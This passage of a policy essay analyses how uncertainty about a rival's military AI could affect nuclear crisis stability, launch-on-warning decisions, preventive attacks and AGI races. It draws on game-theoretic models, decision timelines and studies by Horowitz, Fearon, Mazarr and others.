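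For AI, this implies that openness might not last. If A and B disclosed all their military software today, each would still have a reason to hide its next investment. A state that hides its AI to strengthen its position also hides the AI's failures, which might have reassured its rival.

Fear of hidden military investment can also lead a state to attack a rival that has made none. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) finds that peace prevails when military investments are fully visible, because the threat of preventive war deters any investment that would shift power greatly and quickly. When investments can go undetected, a state may be tempted to invest in secret until it is too late for its rival to stop it, and the rival, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence of an investment. This fear is about the future balance of power, as are models of races to artificial general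 intelligence (AGI), a contested term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work.

### Different ideas of deterrence

Even two states that knew a good deal about each other's software might disagree about what a military move meant. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that this is a particular danger between Russia and the West. She starts from the political scientist Kenneth Waltz's view that nuclear weapons made leaders cautious because leaders could easily calculate what one country could do to another. She argues that AI makes this harder to calculate, and that the effect is most dangerous when rivals have different ideas of how deterrence works.

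English speakers translate the Russian term *strategicheskoe sderzhivanie* as "strategic deterrence", but *sderzhivanie* is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". In the Western idea of deterrence, a state deters an attack mainly by threatening to respond. *Sderzhivanie* also includes actively restraining an opponent, in peace as well as war, with diplomacy, information and conventional forces alongside nuclear weapons. Russia's 2024 statement of nuclear policy says the opponent should be uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation. Russian military thinkers also write about "reflexive control", which means shaping what an opponent sees so that his own reasoning leads him to the choice Russia wants.

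According to Zatsepina, Western analysts often assume that Russian strategists reason as they do. One example is the belief that Russia exploits a "yield gap", an advantage in smaller nuclear weapons, to leave Washington without a good response. Kofman and Fink, two specialists she cites, find no such logic in Russian doctrine. They think Russia wants these weapons for flexibility in regional wars and expects American restraint because the United States has less at stake in distant conflicts.

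Zatsepina worries that engineers would build mistakes like this into AI. Suppose Russia moves missile launchers out of their bases to warn NATO against intervening in a war. A Western model trained on the assumption that such moves precede an attack might score this one as preparation to fire. In the example of A and B, such a misreading raises p, the estimated chance of attack, while doubt about the rival's AI lowers the threshold p has to cross. Automation bias could then keep officials from catching the mistake.

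She also describes a security dilemma over AI itself. Russian leaders call Western military AI a threat and say Russia must catch up. If a state adopts AI to improve its command and control, its rival may think the state is preparing for preemptive targeting.

Zatsepina draws on doctrine, speeches and other scholars' work, and makes no empirical claim about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions. She documents the difference in doctrine well, but it is conjecture that software would inherit the misunderstanding. Human analysts already make this mistake, and a model trained on Russian military writing might make it less often. Zatsepina accepts that AI could improve warning and help leaders understand an opponent, but she thinks these benefits depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust. This seems too pessimistic about warning, because a state can reduce its own false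 alarms whether or not its rival trusts it.

### Reasons for leaders to wait

A secure second-strike capability on both sides is the main protection against the reciprocal fear of attack. Schelling argued that it also reduces the need to react quickly to a possible false alarm. In the example, survivable forces on both sides would make striking first worse for the attacker, because the victim could still retaliate, and would reduce the penalty for waiting. If s and m both rose to 95, the threshold would be 0.95, so only a leader who was almost certain of being attacked would strike.

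A rival's AI may weaken a government's confidence in those forces, but the government can respond by trying to ensure that enough of them would survive an attack, rather than by striking first. Schelling reckoned that 200 bombers safe from attack might be worth as much as 2,000 with a one-in-ten chance of surviving. A government that thinks its missiles have become easier to find can build more of them, move them more often or put them on submarines, though this may start an arms race. A state with a small arsenal and few hiding places is less able to take these steps, so doubt about AI is probably more dangerous for North Korea than for the United States.

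Leaders can also talk before they decide whether to arm. Baliga and Sjöström added a stage to their model in which each government first sends a friendly or a hostile message. Every government wants the other side to stay unarmed, but a fairly tough one, which mainly wants to do whatever its rival does, gains from sending the hostile message because it then knows what to expect. If both governments send hostile messages, each learns that the other is tough but willing to hold back, and neither arms. If only one does, both arm. Because the fairly tough governments send hostile messages, those that send friendly ones are mostly peaceful, with a few aggressors hiding among them. If aggressors are rare enough, peaceful governments can risk staying unarmed when both messages are friendly, and the probability of an arms race falls from one to almost zero.

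History supports this only in part. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that both sides may have been sincere in the 1963 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limiting nuclear tests, whereas Hitler signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 that he did not intend to keep. They also point out that talk helps when one side doubts the other's preferences, but cannot fix an imperfect warning system. Talk may help if A fears that B's leaders want to attack, but if A fears that B's software will misclassify an exercise as an attack, the danger remains even when B's leaders are sincere. Baliga and Sjöström add that their results do not apply to decisions to start a war if the perceived advantage of striking first is large.

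Doubt can also discourage an attacker. Schelling observed that a player who might fail to achieve surprise has less reason to attack, and that both players can benefit from this. Suppose A's president sees an even chance that B's AI has protected its missiles, in which case a first strike would fail and A would lose 100 in the retaliation instead of 60. The average loss from striking first rises to 80. With the penalty for waiting still at 40, the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.67, less than halfway back to its level before she feared B's AI. But if her own attack may fail, she also has less to gain by launching it in time. If that brings the penalty for waiting back down to 20, the threshold becomes 0.8, higher than when she had no doubts about AI. We can't tell from this arithmetic which doubt would weigh more with a real president.

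The bargaining model in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) gives a more general condition. A state that expects its rival to be aggressive becomes more aggressive itself if conflict would do little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, it backs down. Nuclear war would do enormous damage, so expecting aggression should make nuclear rivals more cautious. AI would reverse this only if it led a leader to believe that a first strike could disarm the rival without unacceptable losses, which is a much stronger belief than a general unease about what the rival's computers can do.

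Theorists disagree about whether reciprocal fear can push rational leaders towards war. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, studied games that remain completely stable even though striking first has advantages, and Fearon reports that Powell denied any such dynamic between rational adversaries. Baliga and Sjöström's 2004 model does produce a spiral of fear, but only when there is enough doubt about both sides' preferences and enough leaders are close to choosing aggression. Hidden AI use plausibly adds to the doubt, but it is much less clear whether it also brings more leaders close to choosing aggression.

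*War Is in the Error Term* raises another objection to treating doubt as a cause of war. A state can be uncertain whether war will come only if peace is also possible, so researchers cannot use uncertainty alone to predict which crises will end in war. Nuclear rivals spent the Cold War guessing at the quality of each other's submarines, missiles and warning systems, and none of their crises led to a nuclear exchange. That record does not prove that doubt was harmless, but anyone who expects doubt about AI to be more dangerous has to explain what makes it different.

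## How does doubt about a rival's AI shorten the time to decide?

The usual answer is that AI may let a military detect, decide and strike faster, and a leader who does not know how much faster the rival has become may feel unable to wait. Two clocks limit the time to decide in such a crisis. The physical clock is a missile's flight time minus the minutes that officers need to detect it, assess it, brief the leader and transmit an order. The competitive clock is the leader's belief that the rival can detect, decide and strike first, which makes waiting feel dangerous even if missiles fly no faster. Doubt about a rival's AI affects the competitive clock, but it can also push a government into policies that tie its decisions to the physical clock.

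### Minutes from launch to impact

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes what would happen on the American side if Russia fired land-based missiles at the United States.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the missiles' exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4–9 | Officers notify the president and connect any advisers they can reach |
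| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates, while ground radars confirm the attack between minutes 10 and 15 |
| 17–22 | The president gives the order, the Pentagon transmits it, and missile crews authenticate it |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

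The first warheads could land 27 minutes after launch. Detection, assessment and briefing take up the first ten minutes. Sending the order, checking it and getting the missiles out of their silos take another ten. That leaves seven minutes for the decision.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites analysts who expect the president to have less than ten minutes to decide, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) estimates two or three minutes at best. The estimates may differ partly because of how much confirmation a president would want. In Blair's sequence, the ground radars might not confirm the attack until minute 15, so a president who waited for them could have only two minutes left.

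Missiles from a submarine may have a much shorter distance to travel, and their flight time depends on where the submarine is. In Blair's sequence, the procedure takes 20 minutes even if the president decides instantly. If a missile needed 15 minutes to arrive, officers would have to cut five minutes from the procedure just to launch in time, and the president would still have no time to think. Blair adds that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines near the American coast would probably reach their targets undetected, leaving no warning to act on.

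American submarines at sea are under much less time pressure. According to NTI's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate*, the launch process takes two minutes for American land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines. If an attack took 30 minutes to arrive, the submarines would need their order by minute 18 to fire before it landed. They could still fire after missing that deadline, because an attack on the American mainland would not destroy them. In Blair's timeline, they start firing between minutes 35 and 40, after the first Russian warheads have exploded.

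The physical time limit therefore matters mainly to a state that wants to fire its missiles before it loses them. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress requested, found that the United States would most likely face this pressure over its silos. Submarines can hide, and bombers can move if they have enough warning, but silos cannot move. The study also notes that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning, but have kept the ability to do it, partly because it makes a Russian first strike harder to plan.

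### The fear of being slower

In many crises, a leader would have to decide about nuclear weapons with no missile in the air. Chambers and colleagues describe situations in which leaders might believe their chance to act will disappear within hours or days. North Korea might be about to move its missile launchers out of their garrisons to places where they would be harder to hit. In a worsening conventional war, Russia or China might be steadily disabling the systems the United States uses to find targets. A president might believe that a strike tomorrow would work less well than a strike today, even though nothing would force her to act by a particular minute.

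AI could strengthen such beliefs. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that militaries want AI partly so that they can act before an opponent has finished deciding. A government facing such a military may fear losing a conventional war before it can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It may also fear decapitation, a strike that kills its leaders or cuts them off from their forces. Horowitz argues that these fears could lead states to adopt launch on warning or pre-delegation. Pre-delegation authorizes subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions.

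Doubt about a rival's AI could greatly shorten the time to decide. Suppose State A, in the dispute over the strait, has always planned to absorb a nuclear attack and then decide how to respond. Its president would have hours, perhaps a day. Her generals now report that B has AI for locating command posts, but they don't know how well it works. If she switches to launch on warning and A's procedures are about as fast as the American ones, she will have roughly seven minutes. B's missiles are no faster than before, so she would lose the time because of her own change of policy, whether or not B's AI works.

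Pre-delegation is another response to the same fear. If a commander in the field can retaliate after losing contact with the capital, the president does not have to decide within seven minutes, and B gains less by killing her. But more people can then start a nuclear war, and some of them will have poor information about what is happening. The United States accepted some of this risk during the Cold War. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances.

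The Soviet Union's Perimeter system combined delegation with automation. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and found no working link to the leadership, it transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Specialists still disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. If this description is right, the system gave Soviet leaders a reason to wait out an uncertain warning, because retaliation no longer depended on their survival.

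A ruler who distrusts his officers may prefer relying on software to giving them advance authority to launch (pre-delegation). Horowitz suggests that autocratic governments could therefore accept more dangerous uses of AI, since these would leave fewer people between the leader and a launch.

### How the rival might answer

Suppose A takes all three steps. It builds new warning radars, buys software to screen their data, and authorises two regional commanders to fire if they lose contact with the capital. B's satellites photograph the radars, and B's analysts learn of the software from a procurement notice. The analysts cannot see the commanders' orders, but they suspect what the orders say after an exercise in which those units practised operating without contact with the capital.

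B now has to worry that a false alarm in A could reach an officer who has authority to fire and no superior to consult. B could keep its aircraft away from A's coast to avoid setting off an alarm. It could also speed up its own targeting, hoping to destroy A's launchers before an officer fires them. If B speeds up its targeting, A's original fear comes true, even if it was mistaken at first.

American policy in the 1950s and 1960s offers a partial precedent. In mid-1959 the science adviser Jerome Wiesner pointed out that sensors able to detect a Soviet launch could give the United States time to fire its missiles before it lost them. The early-warning radars that followed gave commanders fifteen minutes' notice, according to documents from the National Security Archive. By 1968 Strategic Air Command was also worried that missiles from Soviet submarines might hit American silos and prevent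 a launch. A command history from that year, in the National Security Archive's *Launch on Warning Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics* (2019), suggests that "a fire on warning doctrine was the best military answer". Under Carter and Reagan, launch on warning and the similar option of launch under attack became part of the American nuclear war plan.

Fear of a faster attack helped make launch on warning attractive to military planners, but Wiesner had raised the idea years earlier simply because new sensors would make it possible.

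There is much less evidence that AI is having the same effect. Horowitz says it is too early to judge empirically because states are still at an early stage of bringing AI into their nuclear forces. Survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz give a hint of how a rival's public might react. British respondents who read about a Russian nuclear threat backed by an automated launch system were more supportive of military spending than those who read a vaguer threat that did not mention nuclear use. However, the explicit nuclear threat may explain the difference.

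### What short deadlines do to people

Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg (IFSH) built a virtual-reality simulation, The Nuclear Biscuit, to study how people behave in these minutes. They collected data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. Each participant plays the president and learns that nuclear missiles seem to be on their way. IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World* gives the time limit as 15 minutes and says the retaliatory options would kill between 5 and 45 million people. *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, an interview with Weiner in Riles, gives the limit as seven minutes, which matches Blair's figure. The 15 minutes may include the briefing.

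Riles reports that two-thirds of participants chose to launch in retaliation, often escalating the conflict, even after warnings that the attack was uncertain or might be a false alarm. While the study was still under way, Kütt said in a news report reprinted in ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'* that "only very few decided not to respond", which is hard to reconcile with a third of participants not launching. Weiner and Kütt (2025), in *Nuclear Biscuit*, archived transcripts of the sessions and participant interviews for release in December 2025, so other researchers can count the choices themselves.

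Weiner said that participants wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway. This fits the idea that short deadlines push people towards launching, but to show it, researchers would have to give some participants seven minutes and others an hour, then compare their choices. In their seminar summary for the Program on Science and Global Security, Weiner and Kütt describe one experiment and two controlled observations. They conclude that a president might not respond rationally to an incoming strike, but do not claim to have isolated the effect of time.

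The list of options may explain some of the launches. Kütt said that the great majority picked one of the three options they were given, all of which were strikes. In a separate survey experiment, which Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reported in August 2025, Weiner told some respondents explicitly that they could choose not to launch. More of them declined than did respondents who saw only a list of strikes. Many of the additional refusals seem to have come from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner thinks these people wanted to refuse but would have lacked the presence of mind to ask for that option if nobody had offered it. A short deadline would plausibly make this worse, but her survey didn't vary the time respondents had to decide.

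Theory on this question is further along than measurement. *Psychology and the Fragility of Nuclear Deterrence*, an April 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models a leader's misjudgement as increasing with stress, bias and sensitivity to loss, and decreasing with decision time. In the model, deterrence fails when this distortion passes a threshold, which becomes more likely as weapons leave less time to decide. The paper states the worry clearly, but it assumes the effect of time. The European Leadership Network (2026) came closer to the conditions of an AI-assisted crisis with a prototype simulation that gave participants uncertain reports and inputs from AI. Its report warns that such AI systems promise speed and precision but introduce new kinds of bias into human reasoning.

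Chambers and colleagues are less worried about the record so far, pointing out that officers in the United States recognized every past false missile warning as false before it led to a presidential decision. They think the United States is extremely unlikely to launch a massive strike in response to a non-existent attack, but they accept that short deadlines may raise the risk of miscalculation.

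### How AI could give leaders time back

Horowitz argues that AI could also give leaders more time to decide by recognising a launch sooner. They could then reason more deliberately and would feel less pressure to strike hastily in response to a false warning.

In Blair's timeline, a satellite detects the missiles after one minute, and the warning teams give their first assessment by minute four. Software that reached the same assessment instantly would save three minutes. If the president got all three, she would have ten minutes to decide instead of seven. AI could do less to shorten the rest of the sequence, because officers must still get people on the line, the missiles must still come into radar view, and the silos still take five minutes to empty.

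Warning before a launch could be far more useful. Chambers and colleagues recommend getting better at detecting signs that an adversary is preparing to act, because officials could then draw up options and consult advisers before anyone fired. If AI picked up such signs in satellite images or communications, it might add hours to the time for deciding, though it could also mistake an exercise for real preparations.

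Better screening would help even if it saved no time, because an alarm that officers dismiss at minute three never reaches the president, and she doesn't have to decide under a deadline. Agahi notes that analysts may be unable to keep up with satellite, radar and intelligence data in a crisis, and that AI could work through it more efficiently. Horowitz points out that tired or badly trained people also make mistakes, some of which algorithms might prevent.

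Horowitz also doubts that governments would automate as recklessly as some people warn. Militaries test their equipment because they want it to work, and leaders want to keep control over escalation. War plans already allow for conventional defeat, so a faster defeat need not destroy deterrence. These are good reasons to expect caution in peacetime, but they are weaker for a government that already thinks it could lose its leaders in the first hour. Horowitz accepts that such a state might be more willing, at least in theory, to automate its warning system.

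The benefits also depend on what a military does with the time it saves. B might give its president three more minutes to think, or it might aim to launch three minutes sooner. A cannot tell which, so software that relieves the pressure on B's leaders could increase it on A's.

### Horowitz's three stages

Horowitz suggests that the hopeful and the worrying arguments may each be right at different times. He describes three stages in how people come to trust a technology. In the first, overconfidence, people believe the technology works better than it does, and automation bias is most likely. Some disappointments then lead to a trust gap, in which people still doubt the technology even though it has improved. With enough experience, they reach calibration, where their expectations match its performance.

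His example of overconfidence is the American Patriot air-defence system, which misidentified friendly aircraft in 2003, with fatal results. He also cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. Those with the aid missed events that it did not flag, and they followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. His example of a trust gap is the Union Army in the American Civil War, whose generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles although better ones were available.

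An invented example shows what each stage could mean for a missile warning. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day of a crisis is one in 1,000, and the warning software never misses an attack. If it raises a false alarm on one peaceful day in 100, the chance that an alarm is real is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

or 9 per cent. If it raises a false alarm on only one peaceful day in 1,000, the chance is 50 per cent.

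An overconfident president has the worse system but believes she has the better one, so she thinks an alarm is 50 per cent likely to be real when the true figure is about 9 per cent. In a trust gap, she has the better system but makes the reverse mistake. This makes her slower to launch, but Horowitz also considers it dangerous, because she may ignore the software when it correctly identifies another sensor's warning as false. He accepts that a little distrust could be a useful hedge in missile warning.

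Not every technology goes through these stages, as Horowitz acknowledges, and a military can slip back to an earlier stage after an accident. The framework is also harder to apply to a rival's AI than to one's own. B can test its software, train its officers and learn the false-alarm rate, but A can't do any of this with B's software. B might have reached the trust gap, with officers who hardly use a good system, while A still assumes they trust it completely. B might also have reasons not to correct A. So A's beliefs about B's AI may never reach calibration, however much experience B gains.

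### Does confidence in retaliation protect against the pressure?

Horowitz's main prediction is that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed. He points out that senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear functions, while Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, which may see their forces as more vulnerable, could be more tempted by automation. He presents this as a prediction to be tested against future evidence. The contrast between the United States and Russia fits it, but could also reflect Russia's weaker conventional forces or its political system.

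Doubt about a rival's AI can reduce a state's confidence, which Horowitz mostly treats as something the state has before AI is involved. The prediction may still be correct in that case, but it is less reassuring, because a state that felt secure last year may not feel secure now. Horowitz says AI-enabled tracking could undermine confidence in submarines and mobile missiles, though he thinks the technical obstacles are large.

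How much doubt it would take to shorten the time to decide depends on the arsenal. Chambers and colleagues think an attack on a small number of American silos would create little pressure to launch, since hundreds of other land-based missiles would remain, along with the bombers and submarines. Doubt about a rival's AI would add little to that pressure unless leaders doubted that even the submarines were safe from it. Much less doubt might be enough to hurry a state with a small arsenal and no submarines on patrol.

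A government might be sure that its submarines would survive an attack and still fear that nobody would be left to give them an order. Chambers and colleagues warn that a president who thought the command system was fragile might feel pressure to order a strike before it degraded, especially if he did not expect to survive. Horowitz's prediction is therefore more convincing if confidence in a second strike includes confidence in the people and networks that control the weapons.

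A state that loses this confidence is likely to adopt new software too early. Horowitz thinks the risk is greatest when enthusiasm leads militaries to deploy algorithms that still have serious safety problems. Fear of a rival could have the same effect, by persuading a government that it cannot wait for another two years of testing. Chambers and colleagues would rather make the nuclear forces and their command system harder to destroy, which would give leaders more time however good the rival's AI is.

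## Can fear of what a rival's AI will become cause a crisis?

In the dispute over the strait, the forecast that B may be able to track A's mobile launchers in a year or two gives A's president a reason to act sooner, even if B's software later turns out to be useless.

Most writing on this kind of fear is about the possibility that AI will expose a state's submarines and mobile missiles, or that a rival will reach AGI first and become too strong to resist.

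### What a disarming strike would have to do

To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to find each hidden submarine and launcher, fix its position closely enough to aim at it, track it until a warhead arrived, and destroy it. The attacker would have to do this to all of them at almost the same moment, because any that survived could fire back.

Suppose A has two submarines at sea and 20 launchers on the road, and B has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, B has only about a 32 per cent chance of destroying all 22. To raise that to 90 per cent, it would need a 99.5 per cent chance of destroying each one. The chances would not be independent, however, because the same software would guide every attack. That raises the chance of complete success above 32 per cent, but it also raises the chance that many of the attacks fail together.

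Movement adds to the difficulty. If a launcher can drive at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction, a sighting that is half an hour old leaves about 1,260 square kilometres to search. Roads and hills narrow this down, but B would still need near-constant surveillance or missiles that it can redirect in flight. After the same half hour, a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour would be within an area of about 80 square kilometres, but it is much harder to sight. Seawater absorbs light and radio waves, so navies search over long distances mainly by sound, which bends with temperature and depth and can be drowned out by noise from waves, animals and shipping. A better model can pick out fainter signals, but only from sound that reaches the sensor.

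Fearon, whose theory of war explains why rivals hide their strength, doubts that even AGI could organise a disarming strike. He gives his reasons in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. The strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation against real targets. Fearon does not see how AGI could even reliably estimate the chance of success. A cyberattack on nuclear command would probably disable it only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

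The defender can also make the task harder. AGI could not predict a choice that a general made by privately tossing a coin, and the routes of mobile launchers could be chosen the same way. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that, if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy navy could follow.

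Edward Geist of RAND goes further in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). As Fearon summarises it, Geist uses theoretical computer science to argue that no computer could merge sensor data reliably enough for a disarming strike. The defender can make the task as hard as it likes by adding decoys and other deceptions, some of them probably designed with AI. This result may not settle the matter, because computers often find good approximate answers to problems they cannot solve exactly, but an approximate answer is of limited use to an attacker who needs a 99.5 per cent success rate.

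B could tolerate an imperfect strike if its missile defences stopped whatever A had left. Fearon thinks a near-perfect defence is even less likely than a disarming strike. A could build hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle small nuclear devices into B in advance. Fearon cites Russia's Poseidon drone as an existing weapon meant to get around missile defences.

### Fear needs less proof than an attack does

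In 2018 Geist and Andrew Lohn, also at RAND, argued that the belief that AI threatens a state's retaliatory forces could be destabilising by itself. One reason is that a defender needs much less evidence to worry than an attacker needs to act. If B has a one-in-ten chance of destroying all of A's missiles, B's president would be reckless to try. But A's president could find the same odds intolerable, because her country's safety would depend on B's caution. A may therefore start taking precautions even if both leaders judge the technology correctly.

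The arguments from physics and engineering therefore do more to show that a deliberate strike would be foolish than to reassure the side that might suffer one. Fearon himself thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely, and worries more about reciprocal fear in an intense crisis. He accepts that AI could make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed against forces as states deploy them today, and that the resulting arms race could be dangerous as well as expensive. Some of his own countermeasures could add to that danger. For example, if A hid nuclear devices in B's cities to guarantee retaliation and B found one, B would have to consider that A might be about to attack.

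Time helps the defender here, because by the time B has its future software, A will have redesigned its forces to defeat it. A forecast is most dangerous if it leaves the defender too little time to adapt, or if it arrives during a crisis.

### Why attack before the balance shifts?

Powell argued that states launch preventive attacks because a rising rival cannot commit to keeping a bargain. A numerical example shows how this could start a war that both sides would prefer to avoid.

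Suppose the strait will earn 10 a year for ten years, and the winner of a war would take all the earnings. A has a 50 per cent chance of winning today, and fighting would cost each side 15. War now is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 15, or 35, to each. In a year B will have new AI, and A's chance will drop to 10 per cent. The remaining nine years will be worth 90, so war would then be worth 0.1 × 90 − 15, or −6, to A. Because A would no longer gain by fighting, B could refuse it any share of the earnings.

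If A waits, it can be sure of getting at most this year's entire income, 10, which is less than the 35 it expects from war. Both would do better with a deal that gave A 40 and B 60. But A would receive most of its share after B had become stronger, and A has no way to make B pay.

A does not have to be sure that B's AI will work. If the AI fails, A will still have an even chance of winning next year, so B will have to leave A at least 0.5 × 90 − 15, or 30. If q is the probability that the AI works, waiting is worth 10 + 30(1 − q) to A, which falls below 35 once q exceeds one in six.

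A's choice depends heavily on the speed of the shift. Suppose A's chance of winning falls by four percentage points a year for ten years, instead of 40 points at once. Waiting is then worth 10 this year plus 0.46 × 90 − 15 next year, a total of 36.4, so A prefers to wait. A also prefers to wait in every later year, although it ends up just as weak as after a sudden shift.

Nuclear weapons change the result more than these other factors. If A would lose 60 from war instead of 15, fighting today is worth −10, and A does better by waiting even if it expects to receive nothing after this year. Preventive war between nuclear powers is therefore hard to justify on these assumptions, but an attack with smaller losses for the attacker might not be. Karl Mueller of RAND, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, lists cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination and missile strikes among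 the ways to halt a rival's AI project. Possible targets include data centres, chip factories, power supplies, researchers and the models themselves.

Mueller considers preventive attack the most relevant route from an AGI race to war. He does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thinks states would then need more than a few years to integrate it into their economies and forces. But he argues that leaders' beliefs about the rate of progress matter more for deterrence than the actual rate. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out a framework for judging when such beliefs could lead to war. According to a RAND paper on the same question, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, war is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change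 and a lasting benefit from being first. The newsletter adds that persuading officials that powerful AI is important could make them more willing to attack.

### Deterring a bid for AI dominance by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes turning this incentive into a form of deterrence. The paper is concerned with superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at almost all intellectual work. A rival that built it would endanger everyone's survival if it lost control, and might be able to dominate everyone else if it kept control. Other states would therefore have reason to disable the project, by means ranging from covertly spoiling a training run to physically destroying the computers. Each state, expecting this, would refrain from trying to get far ahead.

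They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which either side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Their strategy also includes keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and staying competitive. They argue both that states are already heading toward MAIM and that governments should maintain it.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr of RAND objects that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A smaller operation might be feasible, but Mueller notes that attacks subtle enough to conceal may also do less damage. A government that could delay its rival by only a few weeks would have little to threaten it with.

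MAIM also requires a state to know when to act. Mazarr sees no obvious threshold in AI development at which an attack would become necessary, and doubts that intelligence would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues that nations would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. Suppose B's largest data centre suddenly uses twice as much electricity. B may be training a much more powerful model, or serving more customers. If A attacks whenever it is unsure, it will often attack harmless work, but waiting for proof could mean acting too late.

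The threat could even encourage racing. If superintelligence would protect its owner from attack, as Mazarr suggests, a threatened state would have reason to rush to build it in secret before its rival could strike. He and two RAND colleagues warned in an earlier essay of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity. He also thinks the analogy with MAD is backwards, because MAIM depends on both sides being able to attack first, while the nuclear peace depended on neither being able to disarm the other.

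These objections weaken MAIM as a policy more than they weaken the prediction behind it. Leaders might still try to sabotage a rival's project even if the threat of sabotage had failed to deter the rival and their intelligence was poor. A losing state might also accept damage to its own projects in order to do greater damage to the leading state's, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for a queen. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, identifies a more basic premise of the proposal, that superintelligence leads to world domination. If leaders doubted that premise, they would have much less reason to attack or to race.

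Mazarr proposes that both governments pledge not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also invest in intelligence, stay close to the front of AI development, and make its AI industry and the rest of society harder to disable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a similar strategy, AGI Rideout, which aims for resilience and ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons instead of trying to win the race. They model it on the Cold War, when nuclear forces that could survive an attack helped to stabilise the rivalry. Such defences would still work if their owner misjudged the rival's progress, a considerable advantage over a threat that depends on judging it correctly. They are also expensive, and Mueller warns that an attacker can target whichever weak point remains.

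### When racing stops being the best choice

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use game theory in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* to ask when two countries would do better to slow down. In their model, each country chooses either a baseline pace of development or an accelerated pace with less attention to risk. The country that reaches AGI first receives W, and the other receives a smaller amount, L. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose an amount c, which stands for the harm from disasters such as loss of control over AGI, new weapons of mass destruction or conflict between great powers.

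The table gives one country's expected payoff, with an invented example in which W = 100, L = 20, x = 0.3 and c = 10.

| | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | (W + L)/2 = 60 | xW + (1 − x)L − c = 34 |
| Accelerate | (1 − x)W + xL − c = 66 | (W + L)/2 − c = 50 |

In this example, accelerating is better whatever the rival does. Both countries accelerate and receive 50, although both would have received 60 if they had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever

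(0.5 − x)(W − L) > c

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while its rival does not, before subtracting the cost. Here it is 0.2 × 80 = 16, which is more than 10.

If c rises to 25, a country whose rival holds back gets 60 by doing the same and 51 by accelerating. Mutual restraint is now stable, because neither country gains by abandoning it alone. Mutual racing is also stable, because a country whose rival accelerates gets 35 by joining the race and 19 by staying out. Staying out gives up an even chance of winning without reducing the disaster cost.

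A country's best choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to be racing, even when both agree that the race is dangerous. With c at 25, restraint is the better choice only if the country puts that chance below 36 per cent. This threshold equals 1 − 16/25, so it rises as the shared danger grows, but it never reaches 100 per cent. A government that cannot see into its rival's laboratories may find it hard to bring its estimate that low. Abraham and colleagues likewise want ways for each country to verify that the other is holding back. Their model assumes that both countries know all the payoffs and agree about them, and they list private information as a subject for future work.

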